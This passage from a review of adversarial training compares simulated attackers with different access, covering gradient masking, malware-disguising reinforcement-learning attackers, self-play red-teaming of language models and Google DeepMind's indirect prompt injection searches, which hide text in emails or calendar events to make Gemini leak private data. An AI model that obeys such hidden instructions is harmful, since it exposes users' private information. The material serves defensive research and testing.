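Suppose a fraudulent payment scores 0.30 and the fraudster can change the amount by up to 0.1. Lowering the amount by 0.01 raises the score to 0.32, but lowering it by the full 0.1 reduces the score to −0.05, and the payment goes through. A single-step attacker measures the slope of the score at the starting point and wrongly raises the amount by 0.1. An attacker who uses a similar detector without this small bump correctly lowers the amount.

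Adversarial training can create such bumps. If $\delta_{\text{step}}$ is the change that a single gradient step finds, training can end with

$$L(x+\delta_{\text{step}},\, y;\, \theta) \;\ll\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)$$

The outer step lowers only the loss on the left. Making the model robust would lower both sides, but curving the loss around each training input also lowers the left side, because the gradient then points to a harmless change.

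Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of this in the trained Inception v3. A single step reached about 19% of the loss that a longer search found on the ordinary network, compared with 7% on the trained one. Attacks built on the trained network were also weaker against other networks. They caused an error rate of 31.1% in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attacks built on the ordinary Inception v3.

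The clearest sign came from adding a small random change before the gradient step, which raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without the random change raised it only to 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

The digit network's gradients even contained information about the correct label. When Tramèr and colleagues replaced each image entirely with the signs of its gradient, the network still classified 43% of these inputs correctly.

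*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small CIFAR-10 classifier trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards for its outputs) without adversarial training. The classifier classified 48.8% of images correctly when the attack came from a model trained in the same way, but only 8.3% when it came from a model with ordinary training. Adding adversarial training raised the 8.3% to 30.9%.

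### Ensemble adversarial training

A network in training can weaken attacks that use its own gradients, but it can't weaken attacks built on other networks. Tramèr and colleagues therefore mixed the two:

1. Collect several networks that have finished training, and keep their weights fixed.
2. For each batch of images, choose at random either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
3. Build a single-step attack on the chosen network, and replace half of the images in the batch with altered versions.
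4. Update the network in training on the whole batch, using the correct labels.

The developer can compute the attacks on the fixed networks once, before training starts, so with three fixed networks only about one batch in four needs new attack gradients. But training took more passes through the data, about 280 for Inception v3 compared with 187 for Kurakin and colleagues' version.

Tramèr and colleagues tested with three networks that they had not used in training. They built five kinds of gradient attack on each network and on all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks. The table gives error rates in per cent, and its last column shows the rate under the most damaging of the 20.

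| Network and training | Unaltered images | Single-step attack on itself | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Inception v3, own attacks only | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6 | 50.7 | 44.4 |
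| Inception ResNet v2, own attacks only | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

The third fixed network improved the worst transfer result by only 0.6 points and made the single-step attack on Inception v3 itself much more effective. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from separating the attacks from the model being trained, and little from their variety. The method did not protect against an attacker who had the weights and used several steps or a random start.

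Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition. But in a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that a newer transfer attack by Wu and colleagues cut the network's accuracy to 22%, compared with 73% under the worst of the 20 attacks in their own test. That test used surrogate networks held out from training, but its most damaging attacks were single gradient steps, much like the ones used in training.

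This kind of failure was consistent with their theory, which limits the error under a future transfer attack only if that attack is not "much stronger", on average, than the attacks in training. The 2020 note also says that multi-step adversarial training had by then become practical on ImageNet and superseded their results.

### An attacker that learns to disguise malware

An ensemble attacker still relies on gradients, which are hard to use against malware detectors because a gradient might point to a change that no working program could produce. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, faced this problem with a model from a commercial antivirus product. The model's input is a report of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious software. The report lists, for example, the files the program opened and the system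 functions it used.

The AutoRobust method trains a simulated attacker by reinforcement learning. At each step, the attacker chooses whether to add or replace an entry, which of the report's 13 categories to change, and what kind of text to put there. It can't remove entries, because a real attacker would have to rewrite the program's source code to do that. It also can't replace the system functions, because that might break the malware.

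Tsingenopoulos and colleagues ran the attacker against the detector, added the altered reports to the training data with their correct labels, and retrained the detector. They repeated this 15 times. They then trained a new attacker from scratch and measured its success on held-out reports, because the old attacker's reports would have resembled those the detector had already learned from.

They tested a detector that separates malware from harmless programs and a classifier that identifies the malware's family. The table gives the new attacker's ASR in per cent, with a limit of 1,000 or 2,000 changes. An average report has about 1,000 entries, so both limits are generous.

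| Task | Training | 1,000 changes | 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware or harmless | Ordinary | 73.8 | 80.2 |
| Malware or harmless | Gradient attacks | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Malware or harmless | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Malware family | Ordinary | 100 | 99.8 |
| Malware family | Gradient attacks | 99.5 | 99.8 |
| Malware family | AutoRobust | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Accuracy on unaltered reports stayed at about 99%. During training, the detector came to rely less on files, which an attacker can rename, and more on system functions, which the attacker could only add to.

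Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also connect the attacker's reward to a measure of robustness. If the attacker earns 1 for each malware report that gets past the detector and 0 for each that doesn't, the best possible attacker's average reward equals its success rate. The detector is then robust with probability

$$p = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible attacker's strategy and $R$ is its reward. A trained attacker may fall short of the best one, so its failure doesn't prove that $p$ is 1. The new attacker also chose from the same list of changes as the old one. The test therefore shows that the detector resisted a fresh search on new reports, but it provides no evidence about changes outside the list.

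AutoRobust's attacker searches by trial and error, as an outsider might, but the stated threat model gives it full knowledge of the detector and its training data. The attacker can also use a tool that identifies the entries behind the detector's decision, and it can replace those entries. How a simulated attacker searches and what it may see are therefore separate choices.

### Language models as attackers

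When the target is a language model, the learned attacker is usually another language model. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), companies and researchers commonly run an automated attacker against a model, collect the prompts that work and train the model on them.

Many of these attackers learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The attacker writes several prompts for the same task, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a success scores 1, a failure scores 0, and two of eight prompts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every prompt scores the average, so the attacker learns nothing from them.

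*Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that this happens when an attacker starts training against one of the strongest current models. Its solution is to train the attacker against a series of increasingly robust models. A developer who skips this step may take the attacker's failure as evidence that the model is safe.

### Self-play

Once the attacker works, the developer can keep it fixed or let it learn alongside the defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, studied self-play, in which one model takes both roles. A round has three parts:

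1. The model, as attacker, receives a plain request and rewrites it. It disguises a harmful request to look innocent, and makes a harmless one look suspicious.
2. The same model, as defender, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.
3. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

The defender earned rewards for giving safe answers, and for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gained whatever the defender lost on these rewards. Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, so a defender that refused everything would often lose. The attacker also earned a reward for keeping each request's original intent, which stopped it from winning by turning harmless requests into harmful ones.

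Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the game, in which the judge gives each exchange a score that the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. A plain refusal scores zero and harmful answers score below zero. At equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the defender's average score must be at least zero, because it could always refuse. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could bring the average below zero by sending only that prompt. So every answer scores at least zero, which means the judge rates it safe. The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real training is unlikely to reach equilibrium exactly.

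They compared self-play with training the defender by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attack prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a language model with 14 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates (ASRs) on collections of jailbreak prompts, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, all as percentages.

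| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2 | 13.1 | 21.7 | 36.9 |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4 | 8.3 | 12.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 21.0 |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary conversations | 50.5 | 8.4 | 10.4 | 35.5 |
| Self-play and ordinary conversations | 37.2 | 6.4 | 10.6 | 38.1 |

The defender trained on fixed prompts was less robust than the self-play defender on the outside collections, except on DAN when training included ordinary conversations. During training, it had quickly reached near-perfect safety on the fixed prompts, and it had chosen correctly between refusing and answering more often than the self-play defender. Liu and colleagues attribute its lower robustness to overfitting. A fixed set of prompts stops producing new failures once the model handles it, while a learning attacker switches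 to other methods.

Attackers also overfit to a fixed opponent. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its prompts used the same tactic. When they trained the attacker and defender together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the prompts.

Self-play also helped against attack methods that Liu and colleagues had not used in training. The success rate of the prompt-rewriting attack PAIR fell from 21.8% to 10.8% against Qwen2.5-14B. X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded in 62–80% of cases against three Qwen models, down from 76–88%. The attacker used in training had only one turn, so it could not have exposed the defender to multi-turn attacks.

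Other projects use separate models for the attacker and defender. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains both together and keeps the attacker for later tests. If the defender improves too quickly, the attacker stops winning and has little to learn from. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker alone before training the two together. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains one attacker against several defenders at once, which makes the attacks more varied. It also compares self-play with training against frozen attackers, and concludes that self-play is the most scalable way to improve robustness.

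### Google DeepMind's attacks on Gemini

Language models that use tools face another kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something, such as an email, that the model will read while working for someone else. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind simulated these attacks on its Gemini models. In the tests, a user asked for a summary of an email or a calendar event, and the attacker used hidden text to try to get the user's private data from Gemini.

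Shi and colleagues simulated query-only attackers and partial-access attackers, who could see or estimate the probabilities of Gemini's possible outputs. The query-only search, TAP, uses a language model to write variations of the hidden text. Because a tool call either leaks the data or doesn't, TAP scores failed attempts by how many characters separate Gemini's output from the call the attacker wants. The two partial-access searches are Actor-Critic, in which language models propose and criticise the text, and Beam Search, which adds random tokens and keeps those that make the leak more likely.

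The attacker doesn't know the user's data or earlier conversation, so one hidden text has to work in many conversations. Shi and colleagues tested each text on conversations that the search had not used. In every setting, at least one search found a text that worked more than 70% of the time against a version of Gemini 2.0 without defences. Finding a highly successful text cost less than $10.

They then used the attacks to train Gemini 2.5:

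1. They created a large set of artificial conversations with different tools, topics and private data.
2. They ran the three searches and gave the successful texts to a language model as examples. This model wrote many thousands more, in varied styles and for new situations.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe answer by adding a warning to the prompt. They kept the answer only if it ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked.
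4. They trained Gemini to give these answers without the warning. They also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared answers.

They then ran the searches again on Gemini 2.5. For each search, the table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the best text found for stealing a passport number, and the number of queries needed to find it.

| Task | Search | ASR, Gemini 2.0 | ASR, Gemini 2.5 | Queries, Gemini 2.0 | Queries, Gemini 2.5 |
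|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 2,700 | 2,160 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 540 | 1,560 |
| Email | Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 12,519 | 12,519 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100% | 94.6% | 4,320 | 2,160 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% | 16,740 | 12,480 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% | 125,188 | No success |

The average ASR fell from 89% to 42%, but an attacker can choose the search that works best. TAP, which had the least access, was the most successful against both models in both tasks. Against the adversarially trained model, it still stole the passport number in 94.6% of the calendar conversations. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability made it easier to attack with ordinary language.

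The email tool appeared in the training data and the calendar tool did not, so the calendar results test transfer to a new tool. The search methods were the same in training and testing. Shi and colleagues say that any protection against other methods is "unquantifiable".

Reusing old attacks would have given a much more favourable result. Shi and colleagues had 1,799 prompts with hidden texts optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

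New searches can mislead a developer too. Shi and colleagues tested each of eight defences around Gemini 2.0, such as warnings and filters, with all three searches. In eight of the 24 cases, texts optimised against the defended model did worse than those optimised without the defence. They suspect that the defence gave the search poor feedback, much as gradient masking does. A developer therefore needs to test with both new searches and attacks transferred from an undefended model.

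Shi and colleagues found no noticeable loss of general ability in Gemini 2.5 after adversarial training, which they recommend using alongside other defences. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5's prompt cut TAP's attack success rate in the calendar task from 94.6% to 6.2%. *Climbing the Hill* found that the leading models and defences of 2026 were still vulnerable to adaptive prompt injection.

### What the queries cost

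A transfer attack needs no queries to the target. The searches against Gemini took between 540 and about 125,000 queries to find a text that worked across many conversations. *Learning to Inject* (2026) allowed its attacker 260 evaluations for each pair of a user's task and an attacker's goal. These counts are not directly comparable, because an attack on a single task is easier to find than one that works in hundreds of conversations.

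For training, the developer also has to repeat the search as the model changes. At 260 evaluations each, finding attacks for 10,000 training examples would take 2.6 million evaluations, and the attacks might stop working after a few updates. A learned attacker spreads this computation across tasks, because it can write a prompt for a new task without starting a new search. Liu and colleagues found that self-play took 44% to 48% more time than training on fixed prompts.

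The time each query takes can matter more than the number of queries. AutoRobust's attacker made between 50,000 and 200,000 changes in each of its 15 rounds. If Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had run the altered malware for 150 seconds after every change, training would have taken about seven years. Instead, they edited the reports directly, which took about 45 hours. They also checked on a few real programs that such changes were possible.

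### The risk of a narrow attacker

A learned attacker can succeed and take little compute but still provide poor training data, because ordinary reinforcement learning rewards it for repeating whatever works. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that such attackers often ended up writing a small set of similar prompts. It instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which trains the attacker to produce prompts with probability proportional to their reward. If three prompts have rewards of 10, 9 and 1, the attacker should write them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, while an attacker that only maximises its reward would keep writing the first. Models trained on the more varied prompts also resisted attackers trained with other kinds of reinforcement learning.

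However, a model trained on varied attacks can still be vulnerable to an attacker that produces more varied ones. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) compared an earlier GFlowNet attacker with a new version that produces more diverse attacks. After a model had trained on the earlier attacker's prompts, the new attacker still succeeded 22.53% of the time. When the model trained on the new attacker's prompts, the earlier attacker succeeded only 0.03% of the time. A developer who used the earlier attacker for both training and testing could have missed the remaining weakness.

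## Choosing between full-access and query-only simulation

The payments company can train its detector on attacks found by a search that uses the weights or by one that uses only the detector's answers. To compare the two fairly, it would train one copy of the detector on each kind of attack, with the same allowed changes and the same computation, and then run both kinds of attack on both copies. The closest existing comparisons usually also change something else, such as the search method, the allowed changes or the rest of the training, so a difference in robustness may have little to do with access.

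### How full-access training fares against weaker attackers

Djilani and colleagues varied the attacker's access in the test and kept the limit on changes fixed. They attacked image classifiers whose developers had trained them on full-access attacks, testing each on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. For full access they used AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that mostly follow the model's gradients. Among the weaker attackers, Square and SignFlip rely on queries alone. Square tries random square-shaped changes and uses the model's outputs to decide which to keep. TREMBA and BASES are hybrids that prepare their attacks on surrogates and then refine them with queries. The rest were pure transfer attacks. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent when the surrogates had only ordinary training.

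| Adversarially trained model | AutoAttack | Square | TREMBA | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5 | 20.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8 | 16.1 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50 | 42.9 | 15.1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Swin-B | 27.1 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Swin-L | 26.0 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

TREMBA succeeded 89.6% of the time against a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and BASES succeeded 81.1% of the time. Adversarial training cut these rates to 3.6% and 2.8%. Giving the two hybrids four times as many queries did not restore their original success rates. TREMBA's success rate against the adversarially trained network rose above 30% when the attacker could change each pixel by four times as much.

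The models that best resisted AutoAttack also tended to resist the weaker attackers. However, the two Swin networks are much larger than the ResNets, and their developers used extensive pre-training and data augmentation (training on varied copies of each image), so their lower rates can't be credited to the simulated attacker.

The exception was a model that combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. AutoAttack succeeded against it only 25.5% of the time, its lowest rate against any of the models. But BASES and several transfer attacks succeeded more often against it than against networks with standard adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest this happened because the attackers' surrogates resembled the ordinary network inside it. A developer who looked only at the AutoAttack result would have picked this model and missed its weakness to these other attacks.

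The study is good evidence that full-access training also protects image classifiers against weaker attackers. But none of the models had trained on query-only attacks, so the study can't show whether query-only training would have protected them better.

### The surrogate's own robustness

The transfer results in the table depend on the attacker choosing an ordinary surrogate. Djilani and colleagues repeated the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates, many of which anyone can download. The table gives the ASR in per cent for two of the attacks.

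| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | GHOST | 49.4 | 18.0 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | BASES | 81.1 | 17.9 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | GHOST | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| Swin-L, adversarial training | BASES | 1.3 | 12.6 |

Using robust surrogates weakened attacks on the ordinary network by 35 percentage points on average, but strengthened attacks on robust networks by about 6 points. To explain this, Djilani and colleagues compared the models' gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets were closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates, even when the networks had very different designs.

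Against Swin-L, BASES with robust surrogates succeeded more often than Square, the strongest of the weaker attacks in the first test, but only about half as often as AutoAttack. A developer who tests a robust model with only ordinary surrogates could therefore underestimate the risk from transfer attacks by a factor of about ten.

### Training on transfer attacks from public models

A developer who expects only transfer attacks can train on those instead. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who downloads a public model, builds an attack on it and submits the result to the target. The attacker doesn't know the target's weights or training data, can't train a surrogate, and can't refine an attack through repeated queries. The paper argues that a company can stop other kinds of attack by keeping its weights secret, returning only final answers, limiting the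 number of queries and watching for suspicious patterns.

This attacker has a finite list of options, each pairing a public model with an attack algorithm. Sitawarin and colleagues first treated the choice as a game with four public models and one algorithm. They trained four defending networks, each on attacks from one public model. If the defender picks among these networks at random and both sides play optimally, the defender classifies 73.0% of the altered images correctly. A single network trained on all four attacks at once did much better, classifying between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on the attack.

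The full method, PubDef, works as follows:

1. Sort the public models by how their developers trained them: in the ordinary way, on $L_\infty$ attacks, on $L_2$ attacks, or to withstand corrupted images.
2. Choose one model from each group. For two of the three datasets, Sitawarin and colleagues used only three groups because few public models had trained on $L_2$ attacks.
3. At each training step, pick one of the chosen models and an attack algorithm, usually at random, and build the attack on that model.
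4. Train the network on both the unaltered and the altered images.

As in ensemble adversarial training, the attacks don't depend on the network being trained. Sitawarin and colleagues tested with 24 public models and 11 attack algorithms and reported accuracy under the most damaging combination of model and algorithm. Most of the 24 models were not used in training. The comparison is with the most robust published model of the same design trained on full-access attacks. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

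| Dataset | Unaltered, full-access training | Unaltered, PubDef | Worst transfer attack, full-access training | Worst transfer attack, PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 96.1 | 68.8 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.8 | 76.2 | 32.8 | 50.8 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 78.6 | 36.2 | 63.0 |

PubDef was more accurate on both unaltered and attacked images in every dataset, and its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs was within two percentage points of an undefended network's. But other researchers had trained the comparison models with their own data and settings, so part of the gap may come from those choices rather than the difference in access. The test attacks also all used gradients and public models, as the training attacks did.

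The ImageNet model with full-access training lost about 43% of its correct answers under the worst transfer attack, compared with the 2 or 3% that Djilani and colleagues found with ordinary surrogates. One likely reason is that half of the 24 public models had robust training. Sitawarin and colleagues also reported the worst result from 264 pairs of models and algorithms.

PubDef's main weakness is that it isn't designed to resist an attacker who has the weights. Someone with a leaked copy can follow the network's own gradients, which its training never used. Sitawarin and colleagues also leave out attackers who train a surrogate of their own or send many queries. As with models A and B earlier, the better choice depends on how likely a leak is and how much damage it would do. To decide, the company would have to measure a PubDef model's error under a strong full-access attack.

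### Why resisting transfer and resisting queries can conflict

A company that is sure nobody has its weights may still have to choose which kind of outside attacker to prepare for. Zimmer and Karame (2026), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that training settings that help against transfer attacks can hurt against query-only attacks, and vice versa. Their explanation depends on how smooth the model is, meaning how little the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes. They measure the opposite, curvature, with $\sigma$, which is large when the gradient changes quickly.

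For query-only attacks, they use an earlier result on how large a successful change $\delta$ must be:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\lVert g\rVert} - \frac{2\sigma c^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

Here $g$ is the gradient at the original input and $c$ is how much the loss must rise for the attack to succeed. If $g$ has size 1 and $c$ is 0.1, the change to the input must be at least 0.08 when $\sigma$ is 1, but only 0.02 when $\sigma$ is 4. The minimum is therefore higher for a smoother model, and any change below it fails. With a larger $\sigma$, a smaller change may succeed, but it isn't certain to, because the formula gives only a minimum.

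For transfer attacks, the argument is that surrogates are usually smooth. An attack built on one tends to work on a smooth target as well, because their gradients point in similar directions. On a less smooth target the gradients disagree more, and the attack misses. Zimmer and Karame give an upper bound on the probability that an attack transfers, with one term for the surrogate and one for the target. The target's term is

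$$\frac{\xi}{\min L(x,y') - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\varepsilon^2}$$

In this term, $\xi$ is the target's average loss on ordinary data, and $L(x,y')$ is its loss if a wrong label $y'$ were correct. $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the change, and $B$ is the gradient's maximum size. $S$ is the similarity between the two models' gradients, which ranges from −1 to 1.

A lower $S$ makes the denominator larger and the bound smaller, as the argument requires, but a higher $\sigma$ alone has the opposite effect. The bound therefore supports the argument only if less smooth models also have gradients that differ from the surrogate's by enough to offset the higher $\sigma$. Zimmer and Karame measured how gradient similarity changed with the learning rate, so the case for a conflict rests more on their experiments than on the formula.

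The learning rate sets how far each training update moves the weights, and higher rates tend to produce smoother models. Zimmer and Karame trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at rates from 0.0001 to 0.4. They attacked 1,000 images with a transfer attack built on ten surrogates and with the Square attack, which could make up to 500 queries. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The table shows the percentage of images that a single network classified correctly.

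| Learning rate | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 0 | 26 |

The largest effects, which Zimmer and Karame give as 64% and 28%, are differences in percentage points. Both occurred in a group of three networks that trained on separate parts of the data and averaged their outputs. Lowering the rate from 0.4 to 0.001 raised the group's accuracy under the transfer attack from 2% to 66%. Raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.1 raised its accuracy under the query attack from 20% to 48%.

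The pattern was the same on ImageNet, but the drops in accuracy were larger. Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 11% to 20%, but reduced accuracy under query attacks from 34% to 12% and accuracy on unaltered images from 69% to 47%.

These experiments vary training settings, not simulated attackers. The networks in the table had no adversarial training at all, so the results don't show that training on one kind of attack weakens a model against the other. A further comparison suggests that the conflict can be avoided. Zimmer and Karame searched 100 combinations of settings for one that resisted both attacks, and compared the best with adversarial training. For a single network, the percentages of images classified correctly were:

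| Defence | Unaltered images | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best settings, no adversarial training | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Adversarial training | 86 | 69 | 68 |

Adversarial training defended better against both attackers than tuning the settings did, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. However, it could take up to 40 hours on a graphics processor for each model. Tuning the settings is therefore a fallback for a developer who doesn't have enough computing time for adversarial training.

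### Letting an attacking agent see inside its opponent

Experiments with game-playing agents come closer to changing only the attacker's access. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) showed that an agent can learn to beat a fixed opponent in simulated robotics games without access to its internals. The attacking agents trained for less than 3% as long as their opponents had, and won with behaviour that looked almost random.

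In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained 20 target agents to play a football video game, then trained attackers with different levels of access to beat each one. Query-only attackers saw the state of the game. Other attackers also saw, at every moment, either the target's internal activations, or its probabilities for each action and its estimate of how well it was doing, or all three. The game, the learning algorithm and the amount of practice were the same for all attackers.

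All three kinds of attacker with extra access learned faster and ended up stronger than the query-only attacker. Those that saw the activations did as well after 5 million steps as it did after 50 million. The attackers couldn't compute gradients from the game's rewards back to their own actions, so the advantage came entirely from what they observed.

The benefit was smaller when the attackers tried to make GPT-2, an early language model, produce toxic text. The attackers with extra access led partway through training, but the others had nearly caught up by the end. In this test, even the attackers that couldn't read GPT-2's activations could change them, so neither kind represents a user who can only send prompts.

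Casper and colleagues found no detectable benefit from letting attackers see a simulated robot's activations and intended actions during training. They trained the running robot, HalfCheetah, against attackers that disturbed its movements, with and without this extra access. They then tested the robot without an attacker, in 64 combinations of mass and ground friction. Training with attackers did make the robot cope better with these changes.

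The first version of the paper had been more optimistic. *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman) reported the following average rewards under changed mass and friction.

| Robot | No attacker in training | Query-only attackers | Attackers that saw inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 902 | 914 | 1,019 |
| Hopper | 673 | 645 | 716 |

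Of the four statistical tests, only the one for Hopper against query-only attackers gave a p-value below 0.05. The later version used a different learning algorithm and slightly more agents, and did not reproduce the advantage for HalfCheetah. Both versions kept only the half of the agents that performed best after training, and tested how well robots performed under new physical conditions, not against new attackers. Neither version shows whether full-access simulation would help an agent against a real opponent.

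### When the allowed changes matter more than access

A fraudster can't submit a payment with a negative amount, but a gradient search that ignores this rule might generate thousands of them for training a fraud detector. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on such impossible examples still helps models resist realistic attacks. In each of three domains, they trained models on either faster, unrealistic attacks or slower, realistic ones, then tested both with a realistic attack.

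For text, the unrealistic attack replaced letters, turning "poorly" into "pKorly", while the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms. For botnets (networks of hijacked computers), the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD). Its examples broke rules that real network traffic must obey, such as that total bytes equal the number of connections times the bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, also followed gradients, but its examples obeyed the rules. For malware, the realistic attack was AIMED, which alters Windows programs and runs them to check that they still work. The table gives the percentage of realistic attacks that each model classified correctly, with PGD as the unrealistic attack for malware.

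| Task | No adversarial training | Trained on unrealistic attacks | Trained on realistic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Text, offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Text, news topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

On text, training on letter changes gave some protection, but less than training on synonym swaps, even when the letter-change training ran for 20 passes through the data instead of five. Training on TextFooler, a synonym attack, also helped against PWWS, another synonym attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that letter changes and synonym swaps moved sentences in similar directions in the model's features, but that letter changes covered a narrower range.

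PGD, which produced an example in an eighth of the time FENCE took, worked best on botnet traffic. Both attacks made their largest changes to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one network port, so training on either also defended against the other. But a score of 100% against a gradient attack can be a sign of gradient masking, and the reported results don't include a query-only attack that could rule it out.

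For malware, by contrast, retraining on unrealistic attacks barely changed the detector's accuracy against AIMED, a realistic attack. The detector was a random forest, which has no gradients, so Dyrmishi and colleagues ran PGD on a neural network and retrained the forest on the results. They also tried MoEvA2, a genetic search that respected some of the rules for Windows programs, and a version of it without rules. With 1,500 examples from each attack, accuracy against AIMED was between 75.4% and 76.8% for the three unrealistic attacks, compared with 76.3% before retraining and 95.2% after training on AIMED. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples to 6,000 did not help.

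Dyrmishi and colleagues compared how far each attack moved a program's features with the distance to the nearest harmless program that the detector recognised. AIMED moved them 42 times that distance on average, while the unrealistic attacks moved them about a fiftieth of it and in quite different directions. The unrealistic examples covered the region that AIMED reached poorly, and adding more of them did not improve the coverage.

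Access explains the malware result poorly, and the kind of changes each attack makes may explain it better. MoEvA2 and AIMED are both genetic searches that don't need gradients, yet only AIMED's examples helped. They make different changes, although their search procedures also differ. AutoRobust succeeded where gradient attacks had failed, which fits this explanation because its attacker could make only changes that were meant to be possible in a real report.

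The realistic examples were slow to generate. At 45 seconds each, 1,500 AIMED examples take about 19 hours, while PGD can produce 6,000 in 12 seconds. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples don't help at a small scale, they never will, however many are used. Their experiments went up to only four times the original number, too few to support that conclusion, but the results do suggest a quick first step. The company can collect a small set of realistic attacks, check whether a gradient search changes the same features in similar directions, and train on a few hundred gradient examples before generating more of the realistic attacks.

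### Matching the simulation to the situation

The table is for a developer who has already listed the allowed changes. Its ratings measure how well the studies support each choice, not how robust the resulting model will be.

| The defender's situation | Choice that the evidence supports | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's access is unknown or the weights may leak, and a gradient search can make the realistic changes | Train on full-access attacks, then test with query-only attacks and with both ordinary and robust surrogates | Moderate for images. Djilani and colleagues tested nine robust models, but none had trained on query-only attacks |
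| The weights are secret and other measures block repeated queries, so the main risk is an attack built on a public model | Train on transfer attacks from public models with different kinds of training | Moderate. Sitawarin and colleagues found large gains on three datasets, but the comparison models differed in more than access |
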